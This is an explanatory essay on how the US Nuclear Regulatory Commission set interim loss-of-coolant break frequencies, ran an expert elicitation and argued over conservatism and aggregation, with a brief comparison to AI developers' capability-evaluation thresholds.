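# Conservative interim assumptions and the duty to reassess them: nuclear practice and AI evaluation thresholds

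## Interim values, planned studies and reopening clauses: the basic terms

Safety regulators often have to set a rule before the research that should inform it is complete. For example, a plant may need a licence two years before the relevant study is due. Waiting for the study leaves the old rule in force, however badly it fits, or leaves no rule at all. But if the regulator guesses a number, firms build equipment and write procedures around it, which makes it hard to change later. The regulator can instead adopt a deliberately cautious number for the time being, commission a proper study, and commit in advance to revisit the rule if the study shows that the number was not cautious enough.

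That arrangement has four parts. The *interim value* is the number or assumption that the regulator uses until the study is done, so that the rule can take effect immediately. The *planned study* supplies a better number. Where data are too thin to count anything, the study is usually an *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from specialists. The *trigger* is the condition under which the regulator or the regulated firm must reassess, such as the experts' central estimate being more than three times as high as the interim value. It is fixed before anyone knows the study's result, so nobody can tailor it to that result. A regulator who has to decide afterwards whether a bad result is bad enough will be under pressure from the firms that would have to pay. The *reopening clause* is the provision that makes reassessment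 mandatory once the trigger is met, and it sets out who must act, how soon, and what happens to equipment or permissions that depended on the old number.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, developed versions of all four while deciding how much weight to give to the sudden break of a very large pipe. Its staff produced interim estimates of break frequencies in July 2002, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development*, and a panel of twelve specialists first met for the formal study the following February. The NRC's *Draft Rule Conceptual Basis and Draft Rule Language for Proposed Rulemaking* (2004) contains a trigger and a reopening clause. If estimated break frequencies were to "significantly increase", the NRC would revise the rule, and plants that had made changes under it would have to return to compliance. For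 those cases, the NRC proposed to set aside the *backfit rule*, which normally limits the new requirements it can impose on licensed plants.

### The largest pipe

American power reactors use water to cool their fuel. A *loss-of-coolant accident*, or LOCA, begins when water escapes through a broken pipe or other component faster than the normal supply can replace it. If too little is left, the fuel overheats and breaks up, and radioactive material gets out. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), gives the legal definition, which covers pipe breaks of every size up to the "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe in the reactor coolant system. In such a rupture, the pipe breaks completely and its ends move aside, so water pours out of both.

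Every plant needs an emergency cooling system that can cope with that break. The operator must show by calculation that the metal cladding around the fuel would get no hotter than 2,200°F, that oxidation would consume no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and that the core would keep a shape that water can cool. The calculation must assume that one component of the cooling system has failed and that the plant may have lost its outside electricity supply. An appendix to the same regulations in the eCFR also requires operators who use the older, prescribed method of calculation to treat the largest breaks as instantaneous.

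The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) traces this requirement to a worry about containment buildings. Designers of the first commercial plants sized the containment to hold everything that would spill from a complete break of the largest pipe, and before 1966 nobody required a high-capacity emergency water supply as well. When applications for much larger reactors arrived, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, and its advisory committee realised that a molten core might go through the containment floor. If the building could not be relied on after a meltdown, the cooling system had to prevent the meltdown. A task force came to roughly that view in 1967, and the cooling system, like the containment, was then designed for a complete break of the largest pipe. The general criterion became final in 1971. The detailed rule followed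 in January 1974, with conservative assumptions wherever data were lacking or the uncertainties were large.

The largest pipe was the worst case available, and no one in this history started from an estimate of how often such a pipe breaks.

### Why nobody can count the breaks

No pipe-break LOCA had occurred when the NRC's panel did its work. A more recent review in the NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, found only a few ruptures in the reactor coolant boundary, all smaller than a two-inch pipe.

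A record with no breaks puts only a weak limit on how often breaks occur. If breaks arrive at random at a steady rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). That chance falls to 5 per cent when λN is about 3, so a record of N reactor-years without a break rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/N. In the 1990s, analysts used an operating record of 3,362 reactor-years for pressurised-water reactors, one of the two American designs. That record excludes only rates above about one break in 1,100 reactor-years. The NRC wanted to know which breaks are rarer than one in 100,000 reactor-years. To settle that by counting, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 3,000 years without a break. The rate is also unlikely to be steady. Some kinds of cracking take years to start and then grow quickly, so a plant's past record is a poor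 guide to how likely a break becomes as the plant ages.

Engineers had found ways round the missing data, none of them comfortable. The first systematic American study, completed in 1975, had fewer than 200 reactor-years to draw on and leaned mostly on oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for length. By 1999 analysts could count leaks in reactor piping and multiply:

frequency of a break = frequency of a leak × probability that a leaking pipe breaks

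The second factor shrinks as the pipe gets wider. For a large break in a pressurised-water reactor, this method gave an estimate of 4 in a million per year. Its weakness is that some pipes break without leaking first. This happened in 1986 at the Surry plant in Virginia, where corrosion burst an 18-inch elbow in the feedwater piping, though that piping is outside the reactor coolant system. The remaining method calculates crack growth from physics, but the NRC noted that its predictions commonly differ by five orders of magnitude or more, a range wide enough to support nearly any rule.

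Experts therefore have to supply the estimates. Engineers often estimate from experience, but an elicitation follows a set procedure and leaves a record. In the NRC's version, the organisers chose a panel with varied employers and specialities, trained its members in expressing beliefs as numbers and in the common biases, and agreed with them how to break the question into answerable parts. Each expert then worked alone, gave answers and reasons in a day-long interview, and could revise them after seeing the group's preliminary results. The formula for combining the twelve experts' answers into one is the *aggregation rule*, and the choice of rule can change the result considerably. If one expert puts a frequency at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 20,000 and their geometric mean is 1 in 100,000. An elicitation produces organised judgement, as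 the NRC acknowledged when it declined to give the results the weight of actual failure data.

### Which way is cautious

A *conservative* number errs towards overstating the risk, and nobody can tell which direction that is without knowing what the number is for.

The NRC's proposal, an ordinary case, would have divided pipe breaks at a *transition break size*. Breaks up to that size would keep the strict analysis. Plants could use more lenient methods for larger breaks, but would still have to be able to cope with a break in the largest pipe. The agency started with the break size that experts expected once in 100,000 reactor-years. Overstating break frequencies raises that size, so more breaks get the strict analysis. For pressurised-water reactors, whose main pipes are about 30 inches across, the experts' mean estimates gave a size between 4 and 7 inches. The staff preferred the more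 pessimistic 95th percentile, which gave 6 to 10 inches, and then went higher still to allow for causes of failure that the experts had not considered.

The chance that a pipe survives sixty years is one minus the chance that it breaks in that time. An engineer who overestimates the chance of survival has also erred on the high side, but has made the plant look safer than it is. This mistake is easy to spot with pipes, but much harder to spot when a number passes through several calculations and the person who finally uses it knows only that someone earlier called it conservative.

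A number that errs on the safe side in one use can do harm in another. The NRC argued in 2005 that making plants withstand extremely unlikely breaks draws attention and money away from likelier accidents, and could leave operators worse prepared for those. The industry agreed. Its trade body listed six plant changes that a smaller design break would allow, and expected all six to improve safety. The industry also stood to save money, and a few other commenters worried about the safety margins. The general point still seems right, because pumps and generators tuned for the worst break may not be tuned for the most probable one.

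Conservatism also explains why the trigger can be limited to results above the interim value. If that value was cautious, the study should produce a lower one, and the regulator may then relax the rule or leave it alone, with no urgency either way. A higher result means that the rule has been giving less protection than assumed, possibly for years, which justifies a duty to act.

### Sunset clauses, periodic reviews and bans

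Three more familiar devices resemble this arrangement, and people confuse them with it. A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Evidence does not come into it. If the study runs late the rule lapses anyway, and if the rule was what kept people safe, the delay has removed the protection. (A sunset on a permission works the other way, and is the more cautious for it.)

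A *periodic review* has a timetable but no condition that requires action. A regulator might look at a rule every five years, for example, and be free to leave the rule unchanged even after finding something troubling. The NRC's plan included such a review, since the commissioners wanted break frequencies re-evaluated periodically, but it also attached a condition and a consequence for plants. The condition, "significantly increase," is loose because it doesn't include a number.

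A precautionary ban with no study planned errs on the side of caution, as a conservative interim value does, but nobody has commissioned the work that might end it. A measure meant for a period of ignorance can therefore last as long as the ignorance does. The largest-pipe requirement is not a ban, but it has persisted in a similar way, and the regulation contains no date or condition for revisiting the choice of break. From 1974 to the mid-1980s, the government and the industry measured how much margin the conservative assumptions had built in. In 1988 the NRC allowed realistic calculations in place of those assumptions but kept the largest-pipe requirement.

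Every plant must still analyse the break that engineers settled on in the 1960s. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would again offer plants a transition break size as an option. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that he was aiming to send the commissioners a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

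### Evaluation thresholds in AI

Developers of advanced AI systems have a version of the same problem. Before they release a model, they run evaluations, which test what it can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided or talk a novice through dangerous laboratory work. An *evaluation threshold* is the test result or capability level at which the developer must add safeguards, test further or stop. If the threshold is half of a set of hacking tasks, a model that solves 40 per cent is released under ordinary controls, but one that solves 60 per cent is held back until the developer has restricted who can use it and for what. At present, developers mostly set these thresholds themselves, in their own published policies. They cannot base them on accident records, because there are few or no records of the gravest harms in question.

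Caution here usually means setting a low threshold, or assuming that a determined user will get more out of the model than the testers did. But the cautious direction can reverse, as it does with pipes. Developers sometimes ask how much a new model adds to what people could already do with older ones. If they overestimate what the older models can do, the new model appears to add little, which supports using fewer safeguards.

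The timescales are much less alike. The NRC's panel first met in February 2003, and the agency published its final report in March 2008. That wait was tolerable because pipes change slowly. An AI developer that waited five years for its study would be applying the interim value to systems that nobody had in mind when they chose it.

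## Choosing a conservative interim value

The NRC had interim estimates during those five years. By May 2002, when the formal study was still only planned, eleven of its staff had spent three weeks estimating how often reactor pipes break. According to the NRC's later account, this pilot was mainly meant to identify the technical issues that the formal panel would have to cover. But the agency also used the pilot's estimates for a decision that could not wait for the panel.

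The decision concerned the assumption that a plant loses its outside electricity supply when the pipe breaks. Under that assumption, the emergency pumps have to run on diesel generators that must start up while the reactor is losing water. Staff wanted to know whether plants still needed to design for that coincidence. The NRC's *Technical Work to Support Rulemaking for a Risk-Informed Alternative* (2001) describes two ways of relaxing the requirement. The NRC could drop the assumption for break sizes at which a power failure added little to the chance of the cooling system failing. Or each plant could do its own calculation, and qualify if core damage from pipe breaks came out rarer than a limit, for which the staff's example was once in 100,000 reactor-years. Either way, the risk from the coincidence is a product of three numbers:

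frequency of core damage = frequency of the break × chance that power fails, given the break × chance that cooling then fails

A low break frequency makes the product small and supports dropping the assumption. Caution here therefore means setting the break frequency too high.

### What the staff had to start from

The leak-based estimate of 4 in a million a year for large breaks in pressurised-water reactors came from a study that also estimated small breaks at about 4 in 10,000 a year, or one every 2,500 years. The analysts got the small-break figure by updating the 1975 estimate for the years that had since passed without a break.

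The uncertainty was largely an assumption. For medium and large breaks, the analysts chose a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. They used an error factor of ten, meaning the 95th percentile is ten times the median.

Staff had new reasons to distrust the leak-based figures. Hydrogen explosions had recently burst auxiliary piping at Hamaoka in Japan and Brunsbüttel in Germany without any earlier leak. Corrosion had also burst piping at Surry without a leak first.

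Fracture calculations were not a reliable alternative, because their results varied by five orders of magnitude. If one computer code gave 4 breaks in a million years, another might give 4 in 100 billion. The results depended as much on the inputs as on the code, especially on the stresses that welding leaves in the metal. The modellers also usually hadn't checked their results against experience. The NRC wanted a model to reproduce the failures of a plant's first 20 to 30 years before anyone believed its forecast for year 60. The leak-based estimates at least started from actual events, and the staff used them as the baseline.

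### Three weeks of questionnaires

Rob Tregoning, an NRC researcher, presented the pilot on 31 May 2002 to members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the specialists who review the agency's safety work. The NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2002) shows that the audience was sceptical. One member, Graham Wallis, asked whether the experts had had time to make real calculations or had simply said what they thought, and Tregoning conceded the latter.

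The eleven came from at least six branches of the agency, and their specialities ranged from cracking and earthquakes to risk analysis. They heard how earlier analysts had worked, agreed on definitions and on what to ask, and then filled in questionnaires separately, skipping questions outside their competence. Nobody had to invent a frequency from nothing. The questionnaire asked which piping systems would contribute most to breaks, and by how much each system's contribution would rise or fall over the next 35 years. The staff could then combine the answers:

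new frequency = old frequency × sum over all systems of [share of breaks × (1 + expected change)]

Of the eight people who answered about large breaks in boiling-water reactors, six put the jet pump risers, pipes that help circulate water through the core, among their top three contributors. At the median, respondents attributed 33 per cent of large breaks to these pipes and expected a 75 per cent increase over the period, enough to raise the total by about a quarter. One respondent expected an increase of 400 per cent, which would more than double the total, and another expected a slight fall. Tregoning used medians because opinions varied so widely.

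Overall, the frequencies were two to four times as high as the baseline. The frequency of small breaks rose most, mainly because the 1990s estimates had counted only pipes and the staff added other components. Ageing was the most common reason for expecting an increase. The 1975 estimates were still far higher than the new ones, so whether the interim values looked cautious depended on which older study they were compared with.

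Mike Mayfield, another member of staff, told the committee that the frequencies had gone up "a bit". That may understate the change, because a factor of four can matter a good deal near a cut-off. In 2001, staff had suggested 1 in 100,000 a year as a possible limit for a separate purpose, deciding which breaks could have lighter requirements. The old estimate for large breaks in pressurised-water reactors, 4 in a million a year, would stay below that limit if doubled, but multiplying it by four gives 16 in a million, which is above it.

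### What the staff claimed for the numbers

Tregoning did not present the interim values as central estimates with an added safety margin; their caution came indirectly, from how the estimates were made and who made them. Staff estimated conditions 35 years ahead, so applying the results to a plant in 2002 meant counting decades of ageing that had not yet happened. Tregoning also told the committee that he saw the aim as "generic bounding numbers", high enough to cover the worse plants. When he filled in his own questionnaire, he had thought of the plants with the worst problems, though he could not say whether his colleagues had done the same. All of them worked for the regulator, and Tregoning agreed with Wallis's suggestion that industry experts would have predicted decreases.

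The old distribution gives a rough measure of how cautious the interim values were. In a lognormal distribution with an error factor of ten, the mean is about 2.7 times the median, so a value twice the mean is at about the 88th percentile and a value four times the mean is at about the 95th. The interim values were therefore moderately cautious, largely by accident. George Apostolakis, a committee member, pointed out that they fell inside the range the earlier analysts had already allowed for.

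Staff were much clearer that the numbers were temporary. Alan Kuritzky, who was working on the electricity question, accepted it when a committee member called them a placeholder, and Mayfield said they were not even the staff's position. The agency reported the results on 31 July. The NRC's *Transmittal of Technical Work to Support Possible Rulemaking on a Risk-Informed Alternative* (2002) lists a 65-page appendix called "Interim LOCA Frequencies". The title confirms that the numbers were temporary, but not whether they were too high or too low.

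The committee called most plainly for conservative numbers. Stephen Rosen, one of its members, warned that plants might remove equipment or make other changes based on estimates that were too low, and be unable to reverse those changes when the estimates rose. He wanted values conservative enough to last for the life of the plant. Tregoning said he totally agreed, but added that any elicitation captures opinion at one moment and that new information might force a revision.

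Neither man said what a revision would require of plants that had already relied on the old number. Kuritzky came closest when he said that one thing to look out for was a later result "substantially higher" than the earlier one, but someone interrupted before he could finish. He was also talking about a different pair of studies, the planned fracture calculations and the formal panel that would precede them. In the discussion of the pilot, staff made no commitment about what should happen if the formal results were higher than the interim values. The NRC's draft rule addressed the consequences for plants two years later.

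### Percentiles, worst cases and multipliers

A regulator can deliberately build in caution by taking an upper percentile, assuming a worst case, or multiplying a best estimate by a safety factor. All three methods give a higher number, but each hides different information.

The upper percentile has the clearest meaning. If the distribution is right, the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being above the 95th percentile. But the distribution may be a guess. If the mean frequency of large breaks is 4 in a million and the error factor is ten, the 95th percentile is about 15 in a million. With the same median and an error factor of thirty, it is 45 in a million. With no breaks on record, there was little evidence to favour one figure over the other, yet either could appear in a rule as if it had been measured.

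A worst-case, or *bounding*, value needs no probability distribution. An engineer who doesn't know the stress in a weld can assume the highest stress that seems possible. Tregoning told the committee that one such assumption can determine the whole answer, and that the margin it creates may never be quantified. The assumed worst case may also not be the most dangerous one. When engineers check whether a cracked pipe would leak detectably before it broke, they normally examine the spot with the weakest material and the highest stresses. The NRC noted in 2001 that a spot with somewhat lower stresses could be more dangerous. A crack under lower stress opens less and leaks less in everyday operation, so it can grow longer before anyone notices, and an earthquake may then break the pipe.

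A bounding value also covers only the possibilities someone has thought of. Shortly before the May meeting, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's lid. Tregoning doubted that a panel that met a year earlier would have discussed such a failure.

One remedy is to run the calculation twice, once with a representative assumption and once with a conservative one. NRC analysts did this for welding stress in more recent fracture calculations for a pressurised-water reactor, basing the conservative stress profile on a weld at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina. The difference between the two results is the effect of the conservative assumption, and readers can decide whether the added caution is worthwhile.

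The simplest way to set a conservative value is to multiply an estimate by a safety factor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and under the older calculation method, plants must multiply a 1971 estimate of that heat by 1.2. Such factors tend to stay in use after the uncertainty that justified them has shrunk. By 1994 engineers had a better standard, with an uncertainty well below 20 per cent, and the staff's studies indicated that a newer standard could lower the predicted peak temperature of the fuel cladding by as much as several hundred degrees.

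A regulator could not simply remove this extra caution, because the old method also contained known errors in the unsafe direction, and the caution had been compensating for them. The NRC expected plants that used the revised method to make sure that the remaining caution would still be enough to do so. The factor of 1.2 was introduced for one uncertainty but had ended up protecting against others, which is not apparent from the number alone.

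### When cautious numbers multiply

Caution also grows when several cautious numbers go into the same calculation. The electricity question has three numbers: the frequency of the break, the chance that power fails and the chance that cooling then fails. Suppose each has a lognormal distribution with the same spread, and their errors are independent. If an analyst who wants to be safe sets each number at its 95th percentile, the product will be far above its own 95th percentile.

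On a logarithmic scale, each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645σ above its median, where σ is the standard deviation. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so the analyst's product is 3 × 1.645σ, or 4.94σ, above the true median. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the product is only √3 × σ, or 1.73σ. The analyst's answer is therefore 4.94 ÷ 1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the true product is higher is roughly 1 in 450, although the analyst meant to accept a chance of 1 in 20.

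If three inputs each have an error factor of ten, each cautious value is ten times its median, and multiplying them gives 1,000 times the median of the product. The 95th percentile of the product is only 10^√3, or about 54, times that median. The analyst's result is therefore nearly twenty times higher than intended, though no single input looks extreme.

This result assumes that the three errors are independent. If they all rose and fell together, perhaps because one pessimistic expert supplied every number, the product would be at its 95th percentile after all. Real cases usually fall in between. Either way, it's safer to carry the central estimates and their spreads through the calculation and add the margin once, at the end, where the regulator can see how big it is. This also makes it possible to compare later studies with the interim value.

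### How much margin to leave

One commissioner, Diaz, thought the agency's estimates were already too cautious. In *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-02-0057 and the LOCA*, his vote on the staff's proposals for changing the rule, he called the largest break an anachronism because it distracted from more likely accidents, much the same reason the NRC would give in 2005. He pointed out that small breaks were about a hundred times as probable as medium and large ones.

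An undisclosed conservative margin can distort that comparison. Suppose an analyst sets the frequency of large breaks ten times too high, to be safe, and leaves small breaks alone. The ratio of small to large breaks falls from 100:1 to 10:1, and a manager who divides the inspection budget by frequency will give large pipes far too much. The manager cannot correct for this without knowing about the factor of ten. Diaz's objection is strongest against margins that nobody has written down, since analysts can remove a stated margin when they rank the risks.

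Diaz and the staff disagreed about whether the existing numbers were too high or too low. Diaz believed that estimating large breaks from leaks and cracks was very conservative. The staff thought it could give too low an answer because it missed bursts like the one at Surry. Diaz still regarded it as established that leaks precede the failures that matter. Neither side had much evidence, because there were no large breaks to examine. The known failures without a leak were in feedwater and auxiliary piping, although Wallis noted that one of the recent explosions had happened very close to the reactor vessel, with a valve in between.

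An interim value still needs some margin, because plants may act on it before anyone knows whether it is right. Diaz accepted this and asked for "realistically conservative" estimates, with suitable allowances for uncertainty, by the end of 2003. Travers (2004) reminded the commissioners in *Loss-of-Coolant Accident Break Frequencies for the Option III Risk-Informed Reevaluation* that they had required new frequencies when they acted on the staff's proposals.

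Diaz and Rosen disagreed about how long a number should have to last. Rosen wanted one that would hold for the life of the plant. Diaz thought no method could predict confidently beyond ten years, and proposed a fresh estimate every ten years, with a check for new kinds of failure every five. A number that has to last for decades needs a wide margin, but one the regulator will soon replace can be closer to the best estimate, provided that plants can reverse what they did in the meantime.

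It therefore matters how easily the changes an interim value permits can be reversed. A plant can restore an old starting sequence for its emergency equipment more easily than it can put back a pump it has removed. Diaz made a similar distinction in his vote, saying he would support changes to the order in which equipment starts, but not cuts in emergency cooling water flow or in the containment's ability to withstand an accident.

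## Running the planned expert elicitation

The study meant to replace the interim values began in February 2003, when twelve specialists met for three days. The staff had preliminary estimates ready for the advisory committee in April 2004. The final version, the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, came out in April 2008. In between, reviewers argued more about the calculations than about the pipes, and most of all about how to combine the experts' answers.

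### Choosing and training the panel

The NRC asked the industry and its own staff for names, which produced 55 candidates. It approached 25 of them, who sent in their CVs and rated their own knowledge of each technical area. The NRC then picked twelve, aiming for a mix of employers and specialities. Two came from European regulation, three came from reactor vendors and plant owners, four were mainly NRC consultants, and three had done research for the industry. All had at least 25 years' experience. The NRC had also looked in universities, but nobody on the final panel worked at one. The panel was still far more varied than the pilot's.

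The first meeting included training in giving probabilities. The trainers described common errors, such as staying too close to a starting figure, or overrating one kind of accident because a famous example is fresh in the memory. They then tested participants on questions that had known answers and were unrelated to reactors. Participants estimated how many American men were 65 or over in 2000, how common arthritis, diabetes and four other conditions were among them, and how those rates compared with the rates in younger men. For each quantity, they gave a middle value, which they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, and a lower and an upper bound. They were to set the bounds so that the truth had a 5 per cent chance of lying below the range and a 5 per cent chance of lying above it.

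If people judge their own uncertainty well, their 90 per cent ranges should contain the right answer nine times out of ten. On the census question, 14 of 17 ranges did (some of the organisers also took the test). On the rates of illness, only 55 of 90 did. Participants did somewhat better on the ratios between age groups, with 137 of 192. Over the whole test, their ranges contained the right answer 69 per cent of the time.

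The NRC concluded that its experts, like most people, were overconfident, and that they judged ratios better than absolute numbers. The evidence for the claim about ratios is weak, because participants had just answered a question about the same illnesses. But the main questionnaire relied on ratios throughout.

### Base cases, questionnaires and interviews

In the pilot, staff had adjusted the frequencies from the 1999 leak study. Those figures lumped many conditions together, so it was hard to tell exactly what the staff were adjusting. The formal panel replaced them with *base cases*, sets of closely specified conditions that could lead to a break. Four panel members each calculated frequencies for the piping cases, some from operating records and others from the physics of crack growth. The panel reviewed the results at a second meeting in June 2003. Every expert then assessed all four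 calculations and chose one as a starting point. Many preferred to start from operating records, which at least include every kind of damage seen so far.

Experts answered the questionnaire by making comparisons with the chosen base case. Suppose the base case has a frequency of 1 in a million a year. An expert might consider the surge line, which joins the reactor's pressuriser to its main piping, three times as likely to break, with a lower bound of half as likely and an upper bound of twenty times as likely. The surge line's estimated frequency would then be 3 in a million a year, with a range from 0.5 to 20 in a million. The analysts added up such contributions to get a total for each expert.

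To add up the ranges as well, they had to decide whether the errors in the different contributions were correlated. They assumed the errors were perfectly correlated, so that if one system's frequency was near the top of its range, all the others were too. This gives a high 95th percentile for the total and does not affect the mean.

Each expert prepared answers at home and then spent a day with a team from the NRC and its contractors. The team included a specialist in elicitation, engineers who knew the subject and two people who kept the record. According to the NRC, the team found gaps, weaknesses or inconsistencies in everyone's answers, and each expert then had one to four months to deal with them. The pilot had skipped this step, and staff thought this had made its answers worse. At a third meeting, the panel saw the group's preliminary results and the reasoning behind them, and members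 could revise their answers again.

The organisers did not press the experts to agree. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, thought the elicitation was well designed and carried out, but suggested that the NRC might have done more to get the experts to work through their differences. Doing so would have risked letting one or two forceful people decide the outcome, but it might also have reduced the disagreement that the analysts later had to handle with a formula.

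### What the panel left out

The estimates cover only some of the ways a reactor can lose its cooling water. The NRC told the panel to consider pipes, vessels and other parts that can fail with age, in places where operators could not shut off the leak. The study excluded valves that stick open, pump seals that fail, and damage caused by other accidents, such as a crane dropping its load. It also excluded earthquakes, severe pressure surges and, in general, any load expected at a plant less than about once in a hundred years. The NRC studied earthquakes separately.

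The panel also had to assume that plants would follow the rules and would run in future much as they had in the past. These assumptions matter if the results are used to relax a requirement. The NRC warned that a large increase in a plant's power could change its temperatures and flow rates enough to undermine the estimates.

All the figures are averages for the American fleet. The panel considered differences that affected many plants, but the NRC told it to disregard features found at only one or two. Members expected safety culture, the care with which a plant's staff and managers treat safety, to stay as it was or improve, but several thought that poor practice at a single plant could raise its break frequency tenfold or more. The NRC made no adjustment for this because one such plant would barely change the average. That is reasonable for a fleet-wide estimate, but a regulator who applies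 the average to every plant needs extra margin for the worst ones.

### The estimates

The table gives the final results for plants at 25 years of operation, the fleet's average age at the time. Frequencies are breaks per million years of operation at one plant, and each row counts breaks of the stated size or larger.

| Reactor type | Break size (inches) | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
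|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water | ½ | 33 | 300 | 650 | 2,300 |
| Boiling-water | 3¼ | 0.60 | 9.7 | 29 | 110 |
| Boiling-water | 7 | 0.086 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 29 |
| Boiling-water | 18 | 0.0077 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Pressurised-water | ½ | 690 | 3,900 | 7,300 | 23,000 |
| Pressurised-water | 3 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 16 | 61 |
| Pressurised-water | 7 | 0.014 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Pressurised-water | 14 | 0.00041 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
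| Pressurised-water | 31 | 0.000035 | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

A break of 7 inches or more in a pressurised-water reactor has a mean frequency of 1.6 per million years, or about one every 600,000 years. For the largest pipe, the mean is 24 times the median, because most of the mean comes from a small chance that the true frequency is very high. Anyone who quotes a frequency therefore has to say whether it is the mean or the median.

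The percentiles show how unsure a typical expert was but leave out the disagreement between experts, which was large. In the preliminary results, nine members gave figures for pressurised-water reactors and eight for boiling-water reactors. They broadly agreed about which pipes and which kinds of damage mattered most, but their frequencies often differed by orders of magnitude. The NRC put 95 per cent confidence intervals around the group's figures to show this disagreement, and the widest spanned three orders of magnitude. Both the disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty grew with the size of the break, as the breaks became less like anything that had happened.

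Only the half-inch rows can be checked against events. Up to the end of 2006, the recorded rate for boiling-water reactors was about 550 small losses of coolant per million years, close to the panel's estimate of 650. For pressurised-water reactors the recorded rate was 3,600, about half the panel's estimate. Most of those events were ruptures of the thin tubes in steam generators, for which the recorded rate of 3,200 was close to the panel's 3,700. For all other small losses, the panel estimated 1,900, almost five times the recorded 400. The NRC attributed this gap to the panel's concern about a form of stress corrosion that was then emerging in these plants. The agreement on small breaks is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether a 14-inch pipe breaks once in five million years or once in fifty million.

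In its preliminary account, the NRC also suggested that broad agreement with the 1999 study might increase confidence in both, because their methods were so different. But the two studies were not fully independent. William Galyean, who helped write the 1999 study, sat on the panel and calculated one of the base cases, and his coauthor Corwin Atwood was an outside reviewer of the new analysis.

### Correcting for overconfidence

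The analysts treated each expert's middle value as the median of a lognormal distribution and the lower and upper bounds as its 5th and 95th percentiles, and let the spread differ above and below the median. If an expert's bounds were too close together, the mean would be too low even if the median was right. For example, a median of 1 in a million and an upper bound of 3 in a million give a mean of about 1.25 in a million. If the upper bound should have been 10 in a million, the mean should have been about 2.7 in a million.

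To correct for overconfidence, the NRC widened only the ranges of experts whose ranges were unusually narrow compared with their colleagues'. This raised the means and 95th percentiles modestly. The NRC also tried widening every expert's range, but rejected this because it could produce large increases that it considered unsupportable. Suppose the experts were as overconfident about pipes as they were about old men's illnesses, so that their 90 per cent ranges were really 70 per cent ranges. An upper bound of ten times the median would have to rise to about 39 times the median, and the mean would rise more than fourfold.

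Brothers doubted whether any correction was needed. People who are overconfident about census figures may judge their own field better, and the use of ratios and the probing in the interviews should have helped. This is plausible, but nobody can test it for large breaks. The selective correction seems a sensible compromise, although it can't detect overconfidence shared by the whole panel. The NRC also chose it after seeing how each alternative affected the results.

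### One number from many

The biggest effect came from the aggregation rule. Suppose three experts put the frequency of a break at 1, 10 and 100 in a million. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by three:

(1 + 10 + 100) ÷ 3 = 37 in a million

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(1 × 10 × 100)^(1/3) = 10 in a million

If three experts give estimates of 1, 10 and 100, the geometric mean gives the highest and lowest estimates equal weight, because each differs from the middle one by a factor of ten. In the arithmetic mean, the highest estimate contributes 100 of the total of 111, and reducing the lowest to zero would barely change the result. The arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the experts give the same estimate.

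The experts also gave ranges, which makes a third method possible. A *mixture distribution* averages the experts' whole probability distributions, as if one expert were right and nobody knew which. If the three estimates above are medians and each expert's 95th percentile is ten times the median, the geometric mean of the three 95th percentiles is 100 in a million, while the 95th percentile of the mixture is about 440 in a million. The geometric mean is lower because it averages the experts' individual uncertainty and leaves out their disagreement, while the mixture includes both.

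The NRC took the median of the experts' figures in its preliminary results, but had switched to the geometric mean by its November 2004 draft. Between the preliminary and final versions, the mean frequency for breaks of 14 inches or more in pressurised-water reactors rose from 0.039 to 0.20 in a million. For breaks of 18 inches or more in boiling-water reactors, it fell from 2.2 to 1.5 in a million. The analysts had also added the overconfidence correction and changed how they calculated means, so the switch to the geometric mean can explain only part of these changes.

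Arithmetic averaging and mixtures gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles than the geometric mean did. The choice of method therefore affects the break size that the experts expected once in 100,000 years. For pressurised-water reactors, interpolating between the rows of the table gives about 4 inches from the means and 6 inches from the 95th percentiles. These are the low ends of the ranges the NRC considered when it chose the transition break size, which were 4 to 7 inches and 6 to 10 inches. The staff had looked at all the alternative analyses by then, so the higher values presumably came from other ways of processing the same answers.

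For the largest breaks, the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means can be much wider. If nine experts' estimates produce a confidence interval spanning three orders of magnitude, their standard deviation must be about two orders of magnitude. Nine estimates scattered that widely would typically have an arithmetic mean around a hundred times their geometric mean, and one expert's estimate would account for about nine-tenths of the arithmetic mean.

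### The dispute over the geometric mean

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted the NRC to revise the draft before the public saw it. Its *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004) pointed out that the agency's own major risk study of 1990, and later work on earthquakes, had averaged experts' probability distributions arithmetically. The committee also found that, although water can pour from both ends of a completely broken pipe, only some of the experts had counted the flow from both. It asked the analysts to correct the results for this inconsistency.

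The committee also complained that the staff had presented several sets of results without recommending one. It called this "an extraordinary burden" on users, most of whom know little about combining expert opinions. It wanted the analysts to commit to the distribution they believed best represented what experts in the field knew.

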